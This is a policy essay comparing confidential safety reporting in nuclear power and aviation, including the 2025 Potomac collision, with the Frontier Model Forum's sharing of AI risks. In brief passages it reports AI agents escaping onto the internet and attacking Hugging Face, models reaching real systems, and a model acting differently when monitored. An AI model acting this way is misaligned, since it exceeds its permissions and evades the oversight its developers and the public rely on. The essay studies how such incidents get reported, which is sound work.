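The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open, operators misread the situation and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling too soon. Davis-Besse avoided a meltdown, but nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island heard about the incident.

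The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded that meeting the regulations was not enough and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes INPO's two main products.

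One is the plant evaluation. At the time of the report, an INPO team visited each plant about every 17 months and measured it against standards stricter than the law's. The utility must answer each criticism in writing, and the next team checks whether the utility did what it promised. INPO has no legal power and relies on pressure from other utilities. It also sends its evaluations to an insurer that the utilities sponsor, which has money at stake because it covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement power.

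The other is the event report, which INPO uses to decide whether a problem at one plant could happen elsewhere and, if so, to warn the rest of the industry. An early NRC review of this programme noted that American plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year, too many for any single utility to screen at reasonable cost. INPO screens them once for everybody. The work depends on plant employees saying frankly what they and their colleagues did wrong.

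### What the regulator may read

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants and inspects them itself. Its access to INPO's material depends on an agreement between the two that is not legally binding, and the NRC may depart from it when its duties require. Under the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007), access varies considerably by type of record. The first row of the table comes from GAO's report because it covers reports that utilities send directly to the NRC.

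| Record | What the NRC gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities' own reports of events | A compulsory report | The report |
| INPO's analyses of events | A copy that staff can open on the NRC's internal network | Nothing |
| INPO's plant evaluations | Inspectors may read them at the plant, and managers at INPO's offices in Atlanta | Nothing |
| Plant performance indicators | Selected results | Industry-wide results, and each plant's radiation exposure, if the NRC publishes them |

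INPO does not shorten or redact its plant evaluations for the NRC, but detail is still lost because the inspector has to leave the document behind. The NRC's 1990 instructions, which GAO quotes, told staff not to take possession of evaluations, copy them for colleagues or use them as a basis for regulatory action. This is probably because the public can request documents in an agency's files. The inspector had to record having read the evaluation and tell a supervisor about significant differences from the NRC's own findings. The supervisor was also supposed to read the evaluations on periodic visits to the plant. The NRC's files would therefore show that an inspector had read an evaluation, and perhaps that one point in it was worrying, but anyone who wanted to check the original text had to go to where the evaluation was kept.

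The inspector's more important job under the same instructions was to check that the utility had told the NRC about every significant safety issue INPO had found. The NRC tightened these rules after a congressional subcommittee complained about the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, which had received its full-power licence before the NRC reviewed certain INPO reports on its safety. The NRC replied that utilities already had to report serious problems directly, but it then required its inspectors to read all the evaluations.

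GAO found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections, but it did find that the public was losing information. The NRC normally publishes an information notice when it learns of a problem that could affect several plants, and it was issuing about 90 a year. In about 12 cases over two years, it decided against a notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. That is roughly one in sixteen of the notices it would otherwise have issued.

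In one of these cases, NRC staff had noticed that three plants had trouble with the same type of relief valve because of wrongly set nozzles, a fault that could have disabled a safety system. They were drafting a notice in February 1990 when INPO warned every utility in its own report, and they dropped the draft. The public could still find many of the facts about each event in the utilities' open reports, but not the conclusion that the three events were related. That conclusion came from aggregating the reports, which is often the hardest part for an outsider to reconstruct.

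GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had done. The 2007 agreement partly meets this recommendation. The NRC can't decline to publish a notice solely because INPO has dealt with the problem, but it may take INPO's action into account.

### The court case over INPO's reports

The Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group within the consumer organisation Public Citizen, wanted the event reports that INPO had given the NRC. It first asked for a range of documents in June 1982, and the NRC's reply identified INPO's event reports among the papers the agency held (NRC, 1982). A further request in 1984 led to an eight-year lawsuit.

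The federal Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, but its fourth exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since the *National Parks* case of 1974, the appeals court in Washington had treated commercial information as confidential only if releasing it was likely to make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future or to substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. INPO relied on the first ground, arguing that if the reports became public, plant employees would stop being frank and the NRC would get worse reports.

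The courts had trouble with the evidence for this argument. The Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) recounts that the trial court twice accepted it and the appeals court twice sent the case back. The first time, the appeals court asked exactly how disclosure would lower the quality of the reports. The NRC's general authority to compel such information complicated the case. Two of the three judges in the second appeal suggested that the full court reconsider the test itself.

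In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), the full D.C. Circuit ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. It kept the *National Parks* test for information that companies must give the government. Information they give voluntarily would now count as confidential if it was "of a kind that the provider would not customarily make available to the public". INPO never published its reports, so they qualified, and neither INPO nor the NRC had to prove any longer that publication would do damage.

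Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, wrote the dissent. She would have kept the older test for voluntary information as well. Harry Edwards, one of the three judges who joined her, had written the D.C. Circuit's opinion in the second appeal, which found the evidence of harm insufficient. The older test required the agency to show that disclosure would cause harm, while the majority's rule lets an industry that has always kept its information secret rely on that practice instead.

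Critical Mass had also warned that an agency and an industry could agree to keep information from the public by having companies volunteer what the agency could have demanded. The majority answered that the Act does not oblige an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. That reading of the statute is hard to fault, but it means that what outsiders learn can depend on whether an agency asks for information or orders companies to provide it. Later Department of Justice guidance made this explicit by telling agencies to ask whether they had used their authority to require the submission.

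The Supreme Court made the distinction much less important in 2019. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had requested figures on how much individual grocery stores took in food stamps, and a grocers' trade association fought the request. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court held that commercial information is confidential "at least where" its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) lists the vote as 6–3, with Justice Ginsburg joining Justice Breyer's partial dissent. Breyer would still have required some genuine harm to the owner.

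So the test of substantial competitive harm no longer applies, even to information that companies must supply. Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests that the wider protection could make some companies readier to share. The change also matters for AI because one reason to prefer voluntary channels used to be that compulsory reports were easier to obtain from an agency. A federal agency can now promise to keep a compulsory report private and has a good chance of keeping that promise in court. The words "at least where" leave some doubt about reports given without any promise. Companies may also still fear a fine or an order to stop, which no exemption from public records law prevents.

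### Did secrecy make the plants safer?

INPO officials told GAO that utilities and their staff would be less open with evaluators if the public could read the results. They also said that a company that had to defend itself in public might aim only to meet the legal minimum, because a report of its shortfalls against a higher standard would look like a list of failures. Finally, they said that publication would make INPO more like a regulator, and utilities would cooperate less.

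The second of these reasons is the most interesting because it concerns the standard as well as candour. If outsiders read "below our standard of excellence" as "unsafe", an industry body has a reason to lower the standard. An AI company that sets itself a demanding test and must publish a failure could easily have a similar reason to make the test easier.

The best-known study of whether the arrangement worked is the political scientist Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees credits INPO with a large part in improving American plants after Three Mile Island. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry, which gave each of them an interest in how the others ran their reactors. INPO used this interest by showing chief executives how their plants compared with everybody else's. This approach requires members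 to be quite open with one another while keeping the information confidential from the public.

In Rees's account of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure from INPO was not enough until the regulator intervened. INPO had criticised the plant's management in confidential evaluations for years before the public learned of the problems, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little in response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company, whose chairman and president both left soon afterwards.

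None of this isolates the effect of secrecy. Every operator of an American nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there is no group of similar plants with public evaluations to compare. Plants also improved while the NRC was tightening its rules and operators were gaining experience. Safety improved greatly under confidential peer review, which probably contributed. We can't tell from the nuclear record whether safety would have improved less if evaluations had been published after, say, five years.

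Some evidence also suggests that INPO knew of issues the NRC did not act on. *Energy Daily*'s *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* reports that Critical Mass compared 56 INPO documents with the NRC's own assessments of the same plants, and concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues INPO raised in all eight areas it evaluated. NRC staff, however, had told GAO that INPO's findings were very general and that inspectors already knew of any significant problem. Critical Mass campaigned against nuclear power, and a plant can fall short of INPO's standard without breaking a rule, so some of the gap is to be expected. But outsiders can attempt the comparison only if they have the INPO documents, and INPO lets the NRC see its reports on condition that the agency does not publish them without INPO's consent.

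### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It began by briefing them on things that one of them had already published, such as Anthropic's research on jailbreaks, and making sure that the right people at the other companies saw it. In March 2025, as Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains, all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share unpublished information too. It covers:

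- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways to poison a model's training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or manipulate it, and the people behind them;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act autonomously.

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) allows members to use the information they receive for only nine purposes: detecting threats, developing models more safely, planning for incidents, designing evaluations, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal guidance, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in their own systems. These limits make sense among competitors, because a company that warns its rivals about a dangerous capability doesn't want them to treat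 the warning as a product idea. The list doesn't include informing governments, though a member can presumably still tell them about its own models.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged information in the covered categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the shared material to write guidance and build test datasets for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. The May brief adds that sharing had led to concrete safety improvements at member firms.

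The update does not give the number of items, the number of members that contributed, or an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had warned it. A reader therefore can't tell a busy exchange from one in which a single company supplies nearly everything. Some vagueness is reasonable because publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous. But the Forum could publish the number of items and contributing members in each category without revealing a jailbreak, and with only six members it could leave out the names.

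INPO reports on mistakes that plants make. GAO describes one report on the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, which lost off-site power because of poor maintenance and inadequately trained staff. The Forum's categories describe what attackers do and what models can do, and none clearly covers what a company's own staff got wrong. This difference matters more than the lack of numbers. OpenAI's agents escaping onto the internet might count as a capability of concern, under model autonomy. But there is no obvious heading for the fact that on-call staff let the test continue after a security alert, which is what another laboratory could most easily have learned from.

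### What reaches government

The Forum's published accounts up to June 2026 do not describe any report from the shared pool going to a government. The February update lists channels with governments as something the Forum hopes to build, and in May the Forum was still exploring what sharing with governments would be appropriate. Its slides for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology that month, also titled *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), state that the Forum "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

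Governments also hear from the companies in other ways. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee on 4 June that many frontier developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum also publishes technical reports and guidance. So an official may get a detailed private briefing from one company and general advice from all six. But the published record doesn't show officials getting a combined account, such as a statement that four of the six had seen the same attack in a month. In nuclear power, by contrast, the NRC receives INPO's event analyses in full.

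Meserole argued that the hacking ability of the newest models had followed a long trend and should have surprised no one, but he also said policymakers' awareness of that trend had been relatively low. He took this as a reason to strengthen existing channels instead of building new ones. Officials could have paid more attention, since much of the evidence he cited for the trend was public. But the companies had been sharing information about capabilities of concern with each other for more than a year, and that seems to have done little to prepare the government.

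### The Forum's case for narrow reporting

The May brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in several directions. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, usually required by law. Incident response is containing the damage. The Forum argues that a rule designed for one of these activities can harm another.

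An engineer might notice that a model seems to behave differently when a monitor is running, though the cause may only be a fault in the test. The most useful people to ask are engineers at other laboratories, who may have seen the same thing and could start checking that afternoon. A state agency probably couldn't help. If telling the other laboratories also starts a legal deadline for reporting to the regulator, the company's lawyers will want to read the message first, and they may well decide not to send such a doubtful observation. Then neither the regulator nor the other laboratories hear about it. The brief therefore says that taking part in a sharing scheme should not create a duty to report, and that near misses and early signs usually belong in voluntary channels.

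It also argues that a broad definition brings in so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find. Meserole made this point to Congress as a preference for "signal rather than volume". A vague definition leads companies to report different things, so their figures can't be compared. Deadlines can also fall before anyone has had time to do the required analysis. And a reporting law doesn't provide the agency with staff who know what to do with the reports, which is a fair point about state emergency offices that are new to AI.

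An invented example shows when that is right. Suppose a regulator can investigate 50 reports a year in depth. A narrow rule brings it 40, of which 8 are serious, and it investigates them all. A broad rule brings it 1,000, of which 20 are serious. If staff choose 50 at random, they will find on average

50 × 20 / 1,000 = 1

serious case, and the broad rule has made things much worse. But suppose a quick first reading picks out 80% of the serious reports and wrongly picks out 3% of the other 980. That leaves

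0.8 × 20 + 0.03 × 980 ≈ 16 + 29 = 45

reports, which the staff have time for, and they find 16 serious cases, twice as many as under the narrow rule. If the first reading is clumsier and wrongly picks out 20% of the others, 212 reports remain, and investigating 50 of those finds about 4.

More reports help, then, if somebody can sort them well, and the Forum is right that this can't be taken for granted. But narrowing the definition just moves the sorting into each company, where lawyers decide case by case without knowing what the other companies have seen. Three separate plants, each judging alone, could easily have dismissed the three badly set relief valves.

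### How well nuclear power supports that case

Federal rules require utilities to report events such as reactor shutdowns and departures from a plant's technical specifications to the NRC, so it learns of near misses even when utilities would not volunteer them. Most of these events hurt nobody, and the reports are public. INPO keeps its analysis of the events and its opinion of how well each plant is run confidential. The Forum's proposal would keep this kind of private discussion without the broad duty to report, leaving companies to decide whether to share most of the facts. Aviation, like nuclear power, has both confidential and compulsory reporting.

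The brief's point about sharing holds up better against this than its point about near misses. A nuclear utility's duty to report comes from the event itself, and talking to INPO neither creates nor cancels it. The agreement between the NRC and INPO adds a sensible incentive, because when an INPO evaluation leads a utility to discover that it has broken a rule, the NRC treats the violation as one the utility found itself. AI law could copy this arrangement directly. A company could speak freely to its rivals about an odd result without triggering a reporting deadline, as the Forum wants, but it would still have to report an agent that broke into another company's server, whether or not anyone had discussed it.

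| | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs to the industry body | Every US operator | Six companies, without xAI |
| What it shares about members' own mistakes | Analyses of events, including errors by staff | No clear category |
| What the regulator sees of it | Event analyses in full; plant evaluations by reading them on site | No reports described so far |
| What else the regulator has | Compulsory reports of minor events; its own inspectors at each plant | Compulsory reports of severe incidents in some places; voluntary briefings |
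| Power to stop an operator | Can shut a plant | No formal licence; California is considering emergency powers |

On-site inspectors matter as much as the reporting rules. NRC staff could leave INPO's evaluations with the utility because they worked at the plant and could inspect the equipment themselves. No AI regulator has inspectors working inside AI companies, so an AI regulator would lose much more information than the NRC does if the industry body's findings were kept confidential.

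Even the NRC, a strong regulator, relied on INPO a little. In 1982 it cut one kind of special inspection from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing something similar. GAO's account suggests this was not a disaster. The inspections looked mainly at management, and inspectors on one of them had failed to foresee a serious breakdown of the water supply at Davis-Besse in the mid-1980s, after which the NRC switched to examining the equipment itself. The NRC was able to switch because it had its own inspection programme and could see that part of it was failing, whereas a government that had left the job to an industry body might not have found out.

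In INPO's early decades, most utilities sold electricity in territories where they had no rival, so admitting a maintenance problem to another utility carried little commercial risk. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and they will probably share less unless what they share is very firmly protected. It is also less clear that an accident at one AI company would hurt the others. A bad enough accident might lead to regulation of them all, but after a smaller one customers may just move to a competitor.

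The 2026 agent incidents are a rough test of how much a private channel can do by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been in the sharing agreement for over a year when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations only after OpenAI had publicly described the attack, and found that its models had also reached real systems. The Forum may have passed on warnings that nobody has disclosed. But OpenAI's leaders didn't know in early July what one of their own teams had seen in May, and a company can't share a near miss that its staff haven't reported to management. A compulsory duty to report wouldn't have fixed that immediately, but it would have made someone at OpenAI responsible for asking teams about near misses.

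## Aviation safety reports and the 2025 Washington collision

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the best-known confidential reporting scheme in American aviation. Unlike INPO, it has a database that anyone can search.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. As at Three Mile Island, an earlier near miss could have served as a warning. Six weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and runs air traffic control, started a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the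 FAA handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots.

### How NASA handles a pilot's report

A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake has ten days to report it to NASA. If the pilot does so and the FAA learns of the violation another way, the FAA can still put it on the pilot's record but will waive the fine or suspension. The pilot loses this protection if the act was deliberate or criminal, if it involved an accident, if it showed that the pilot was not qualified to fly, or if the FAA has found the pilot in violation in the past five years. The report is off limits to the FAA's enforcement staff unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

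The National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the 2025 crash, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes how NASA processes aviation safety reports. Specialists first screen the reports for hazards and alert the people responsible when they find a critical one. Analysts then combine reports about the same event, remove identifying details, and code the result for the public database. Until they remove the reporter's name, they can phone the reporter to ask about anything the report left out.

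One ASRS report from April 2024 shows how much detail survives. An airliner was landing at Washington's Reagan National Airport when its collision-avoidance system warned of a helicopter about 300 feet below. The crew followed the system's instructions and landed normally. The pilot wrote, "We never received a warning of the traffic from ATC", and suggested timing arrivals to keep them further from helicopters on the river.

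That explains what went wrong and proposes a sensible remedy. But public entries give only the month and a rough time of day, so the reader can't find the flight on radar, identify the helicopter, or ask its crew whether they had seen the airliner. The reader also can't tell whether ten similar reports came from ten pilots or from one who was especially worried.

### Pooling the airlines' data

Airlines have their own version, the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which a committee of managers, union representatives and FAA staff reviews employees' reports. If the committee accepts a report, nobody can use it to discipline the employee, and the law protects it from public disclosure. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme. Many airlines also collect data from flight recorders, which can show a dangerous approach that the crew did not report.

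Since 2007, much of this material has gone into Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme the FAA oversees. MITRE, a non-profit research company, removes identifying details from the airlines' data, combines it and gives participants the results. By 2024 ASIAS had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines. It could draw on hundreds of thousands of reports from pilots and controllers, radar data from more than 120 million flights, and recorder data from more than 32 million.

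Participants may ask for aggregated results, but the public has no access to the airlines' data. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB, which investigates accidents, can ask only for information related to specific accidents involving US airlines. ASIAS's executive board must approve each request and anything the NTSB wants to publish. NTSB investigators therefore can't use the airlines' data to check a suspected danger that hasn't yet caused an accident.

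### Europe's compulsory version

Since November 2015, the European Union's Regulation 376/2014 has required pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report within 72 hours any event on an official list, which includes near collisions. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the event reveals a safety risk, the employer must send its first findings within 30 days and should normally finish its analysis within three months. In the United States, no regulation requires pilots to report a near collision to the FAA, although controllers must report certain events.

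The regulation has two levels of de-identification. Official databases must leave out the names of individuals but may keep the airline's name. Authorities can therefore see that three reports came from a single airline, which the regulator in the invented AI case could not do. An anonymised report also leaves out the organisation and any detail that could reveal who was involved. The public gets an annual review with aggregated, anonymised information.

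In return, governments must not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they know about only because someone reported them, and employers must not punish staff for what they report. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk.

### Does immunity produce more reports?

Until 2001, a Danish air traffic controller who admitted a mistake risked punishment, and journalists could obtain the report. A new law then made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of penalties. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the first year of the new system.

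Reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow rose by less, from about 15 to between 40 and 50. Flying in Denmark almost certainly didn't become three times as dangerous in a year, so controllers had probably not been reporting most of these events. But Denmark introduced the duty, the confidentiality and the immunity together, so its figures can't show how much each contributed.

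A count of reports is a poor measure of danger. It may rise because there are more incidents or because staff report them more honestly, and it may fall because staff have stopped trusting the system. Figures from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) have the same weakness. If ASRS receives 50 reports of a problem, the problem has probably happened at least 50 times, but those reports aren't enough to work out how often it happens.

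Immunity does not always lead people to report hazards. The NTSB found that the US Army units that fly helicopters around Washington had a generally non-punitive climate and that staff felt comfortable raising safety concerns. Yet the brigade's pilots filed no hazard reports in the year before the 2025 collision. The Army pilots gave no reason, but the NTSB cites research in which other pilots said they did not report because of the effort of filing, fear of the consequences, and doubt that anything would change.

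Managers can also discourage reports without punishing anyone formally. Controllers at Reagan National filed about 40 protected reports a year and told investigators they felt comfortable doing so. But a former quality control specialist at the tower said that controllers mostly did not report losses of separation, and that managers often discouraged such reports because they made the tower "look bad". She said she had faced retaliation for raising her concerns. Safe harbours would protect AI companies from their regulators, but they might not help an engineer whose manager discourages reports.

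### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided about half a mile from Reagan National and fell into the Potomac River. All 67 people aboard died.

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) described to Congress the events leading up to the collision. The controller had asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which brought them in over the river from the southeast. The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, and the instructor pilot replied that they had it in sight and would keep clear of it, but he was probably looking at another aircraft's lights. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but they didn't hear the instruction because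 someone on the helicopter was pressing a microphone button.

The Black Hawk was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a ceiling of 200 feet. Even at that height, a helicopter directly over the bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to runway 33. The Black Hawk hit the jet at about 278 feet, and its altimeters had probably been reading about 100 feet too low.

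### What the records already held

Six weeks later, the NTSB published a preliminary report with two counts of how often airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. The larger count, reproduced in The Aviationist's *NTSB Issues Preliminary Report on Potomac River Mid-Air Collision* (2025), was 15,214 occurrences in a period with 944,179 airline arrivals and departures. The two aircraft were very close in 85 of the occurrences. Homendy told FlightGlobal on the day of publication that "there clearly were indicators".

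The final report confirms both numbers. Aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically in 15,214 encounters, and within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically in 85 of them.

The larger figure comes from radar data, which do not show whether a helicopter pilot had the airliner in sight and was deliberately keeping clear, as the rules allowed, so it is not a count of near misses. The 85 events are harder to explain this way. They happened about twice a month, always while an airliner was arriving.

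Other systems held records too, and they gave very different impressions of the danger.

| Source | Period | Close calls near the airport | Per year | Who could see the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 | Anyone |
| FAA near-collision database | 1987–March 2021 | 30, including some without helicopters | 0.9 | Anyone |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011–August 2023 | 26 | 2.1 | FAA, ASIAS |
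| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 | 8.2 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Airline pilots' reports | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 | 17.9 | Each airline for its own, ASIAS |
| Radar, very close encounters | October 2021–December 2024 | 85 | 26 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019–February 2025 | None | 0 | Army |

The pilots' reports and the radar encounters both total 85 by coincidence, and some events probably appear in several rows. Even so, someone relying on the public databases would have thought close calls happened about once or twice a year, while the airlines' pilots were reporting about 18 a year and radar showed 26 very close encounters.

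The public reports described the danger well. One pilot approaching runway 33 had written that a helicopter crew confirmed they had the airliner in sight and then seemed to turn straight into its path, which is close to what happened in 2025. De-identification hadn't removed the lesson, but readers couldn't tell from the reports how often such encounters happened. Somebody needed to combine the reports with the radar data, which could have shown how often they happened but not why the helicopter had turned.

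That would have been harder than it sounds because the FAA had no standard definition of "too close". Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that early and later counts of close encounters had conflicted, and that the NTSB had set up a special group to sort out the data. Changing the threshold could reduce the count from thousands to dozens.

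The NTSB's own summary also lost some detail. In a presentation about helicopters and airliners, one of Price's slides lists 15 collision-avoidance instructions a month. According to the full report, this figure covers conflicts with any aircraft within 10 nautical miles. Analysts could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 of the 366 cases, and in 56 of those 123 it was a helicopter. Recorder data for encounters with helicopters alone gave 1.6 instructions a month.

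### Who had warned the FAA

Controllers at Reagan National formed a working group on helicopters in 2013. That year a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the area where the 2025 accident happened, and the group proposed moving this stretch of Route 4 east, over a motorway. Former members told the NTSB that they received no formal answer and raised the idea again in later years. One recalled hearing that the route had to stay because of "continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB could not obtain any document recording the proposals or replies.

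In 2022, the group made a more modest request, asking the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart where pilots should take extra care. One was the point where Route 4 passed under the approach to runway 33. The FAA's charting office refused because, under its rules, hotspots were for aircraft moving on the ground. But it accepted the changes to helicopter zones that the group had proposed in response to noise complaints.

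These controllers had noticed a pattern, partly from the FAA's own automated risk reports, located the danger and suggested a remedy, as a reporting system is supposed to do. Their information reached people with the power to act on it, though probably with much less of the evidence behind it. A chart specialist who receives a request for a new symbol may not realize that a safety risk prompted it.

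### Why the FAA missed the danger

The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to nearly every source in the table. It monitored collision risk across the country and had concluded that Reagan National was not an outlier. On one measure the airport looked safer than average, with 13.9 collision-avoidance instructions per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationally.

That measure missed encounters just short of the runway, where Route 4 crossed the approach. Below about 900 feet, the system stops telling descending pilots to climb or dive, because it would give too many false alarms near the ground. It still gives a milder warning at lower heights, but about half of the airliners using the airport were not set up to record it for later analysis. ASIAS had identified some risk near two bridges further from the airport, but not the danger closer in.

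The FAA also combined all of an airport's traffic, which can hide a dangerous runway. Runway 33 took about 7% of landings when aircraft were arriving from the south. Suppose (with invented rates) that landings there carried five times the national average risk, while all the others carried half of it. The airport's overall risk would be

0.93 × 0.5 + 0.07 × 5 ≈ 0.8

times the national average. An analyst who looked only at airport totals would move on to somewhere else.

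The FAA did not use some of the most useful data, its flight-path records, to track close encounters or helicopters flying too high until after the accident. It then found 348 cases since 2018 in which aircraft on the helicopter routes and airliners had come within 500 feet of each other. It also found that about half of the helicopters on the northern part of Route 4 had gone above the height limit at least once. The FAA could not show that it had carried out the annual reviews of the helicopter routes that its own rules required.

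Another FAA system did search for dangerous encounters automatically, and it flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed them and classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls during the same period. The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. Reviewers could therefore accept an encounter because the helicopter pilot had promised to keep clear, even if the two aircraft then came much too close.

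### What confidentiality hid

Confidentiality kept information from people who might have used it. PSA could not see the FAA's radar-based data on close encounters, and it told the NTSB that it had not identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters at the airport. Even after the collision killed 67 people, the NTSB received only high-level summaries of the airline pilots' and controllers' voluntary reports. The FAA had used an AI model to sort the reports into themes. Investigators could read individual accounts in the public ASRS database, but not those 85 pilots' reports.

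Military security also made the public data less useful. Aircraft broadcast their positions, and companies sell the data, so an outsider could in principle have counted close encounters. But the Army allowed crews to turn the broadcasts off for missions it considered sensitive, including some training flights. About 79% of helicopter flights on the Washington routes were military. The accident helicopter had left no broadcast data for two years, and because of a faulty transponder setting, it wasn't broadcasting even when its crew probably thought it was.

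The FAA could have found the danger under the existing rules, because it had the radar data, most of the reports and the controllers' proposals. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blames the FAA for putting the route so close to the approach, failing to review the available data, and ignoring recommendations. It lists poor data sharing further down, as a contributing factor. That order seems right, although looser rules would have let more people find the danger.

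Other information did not reach the people who could use it, although nobody had decided to keep it secret. When a helicopter without a collision-avoidance system triggered an alert in an airliner, the helicopter's crew might never know. Helicopter operators said that nobody routinely told them about these events. One operator changed its procedures after learning of its part in them. The Army said the information would have been useful, but it did not take part in ASIAS or ask the FAA for data. It also had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data for safety, because the Pentagon required one but did not fund it. The FAA's public database of near collisions stopped receiving new entries in 2021 because of a software change.

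Pilots' reports also need more protection than radar tracks. Pilots may stop admitting mistakes if newspapers print their admissions. Radar will record the next encounter whatever happens to the last record, so publishing a count of close encounters does little to discourage pilots from admitting mistakes. AI companies' automatic logs are more like radar tracks in this respect, although they may contain trade secrets or dangerous instructions, which flight paths do not.

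### A public count

The NTSB has asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of where they happen. The database would let an airline, a helicopter operator or a local newspaper notice a cluster without seeing any pilots' reports. The NTSB also wants the FAA to promptly tell everyone involved in a near collision, while the data still exist.

Reporting a problem directly to the other party doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed. In August 2026 a presidential helicopter and an Envoy Air flight came too close at the same airport. NOTUS's *DCA Warned About Communications Issues with Marine One Before August Safety Incident* reports that tower staff had already complained to the Marine squadron that they weren't getting the required three-minute warning before take-off. The two sides had agreed to find other ways to reach each other.

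A public count may also alarm passengers, and that concern has been a reason for secrecy before. Between 2001 and 2004, NASA ran a telephone survey called the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). Interviewers asked roughly 24,000 airline pilots how often they had recently experienced bird strikes, near collisions and other events. Because NASA chose the pilots at random, it could estimate how common each problem was. ASRS relies on voluntary reports, so it cannot do this.

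The Associated Press asked for the survey results, and in 2007 NASA refused, partly because releasing them could damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. The AP reported that the survey had found far more near collisions and bird strikes than other government monitoring showed.

NASA had some reason to interpret the figures cautiously, because pilots' memories are imperfect and several pilots may describe the same event. But it could have published the results and explained these problems alongside them. Withholding results to protect public confidence is worse than withholding a pilot's name, because the reason for secrecy grows stronger as the findings become more worrying. It also doesn't make pilots more candid, as keeping their names private can. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, rejected public confidence as a reason for withholding the data when he appeared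 before Congress, and promised to release it. NASA published a first batch on 31 December 2007, three years after the interviews had ended, with details removed to protect the pilots' identities.

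## Bank reporting and JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss

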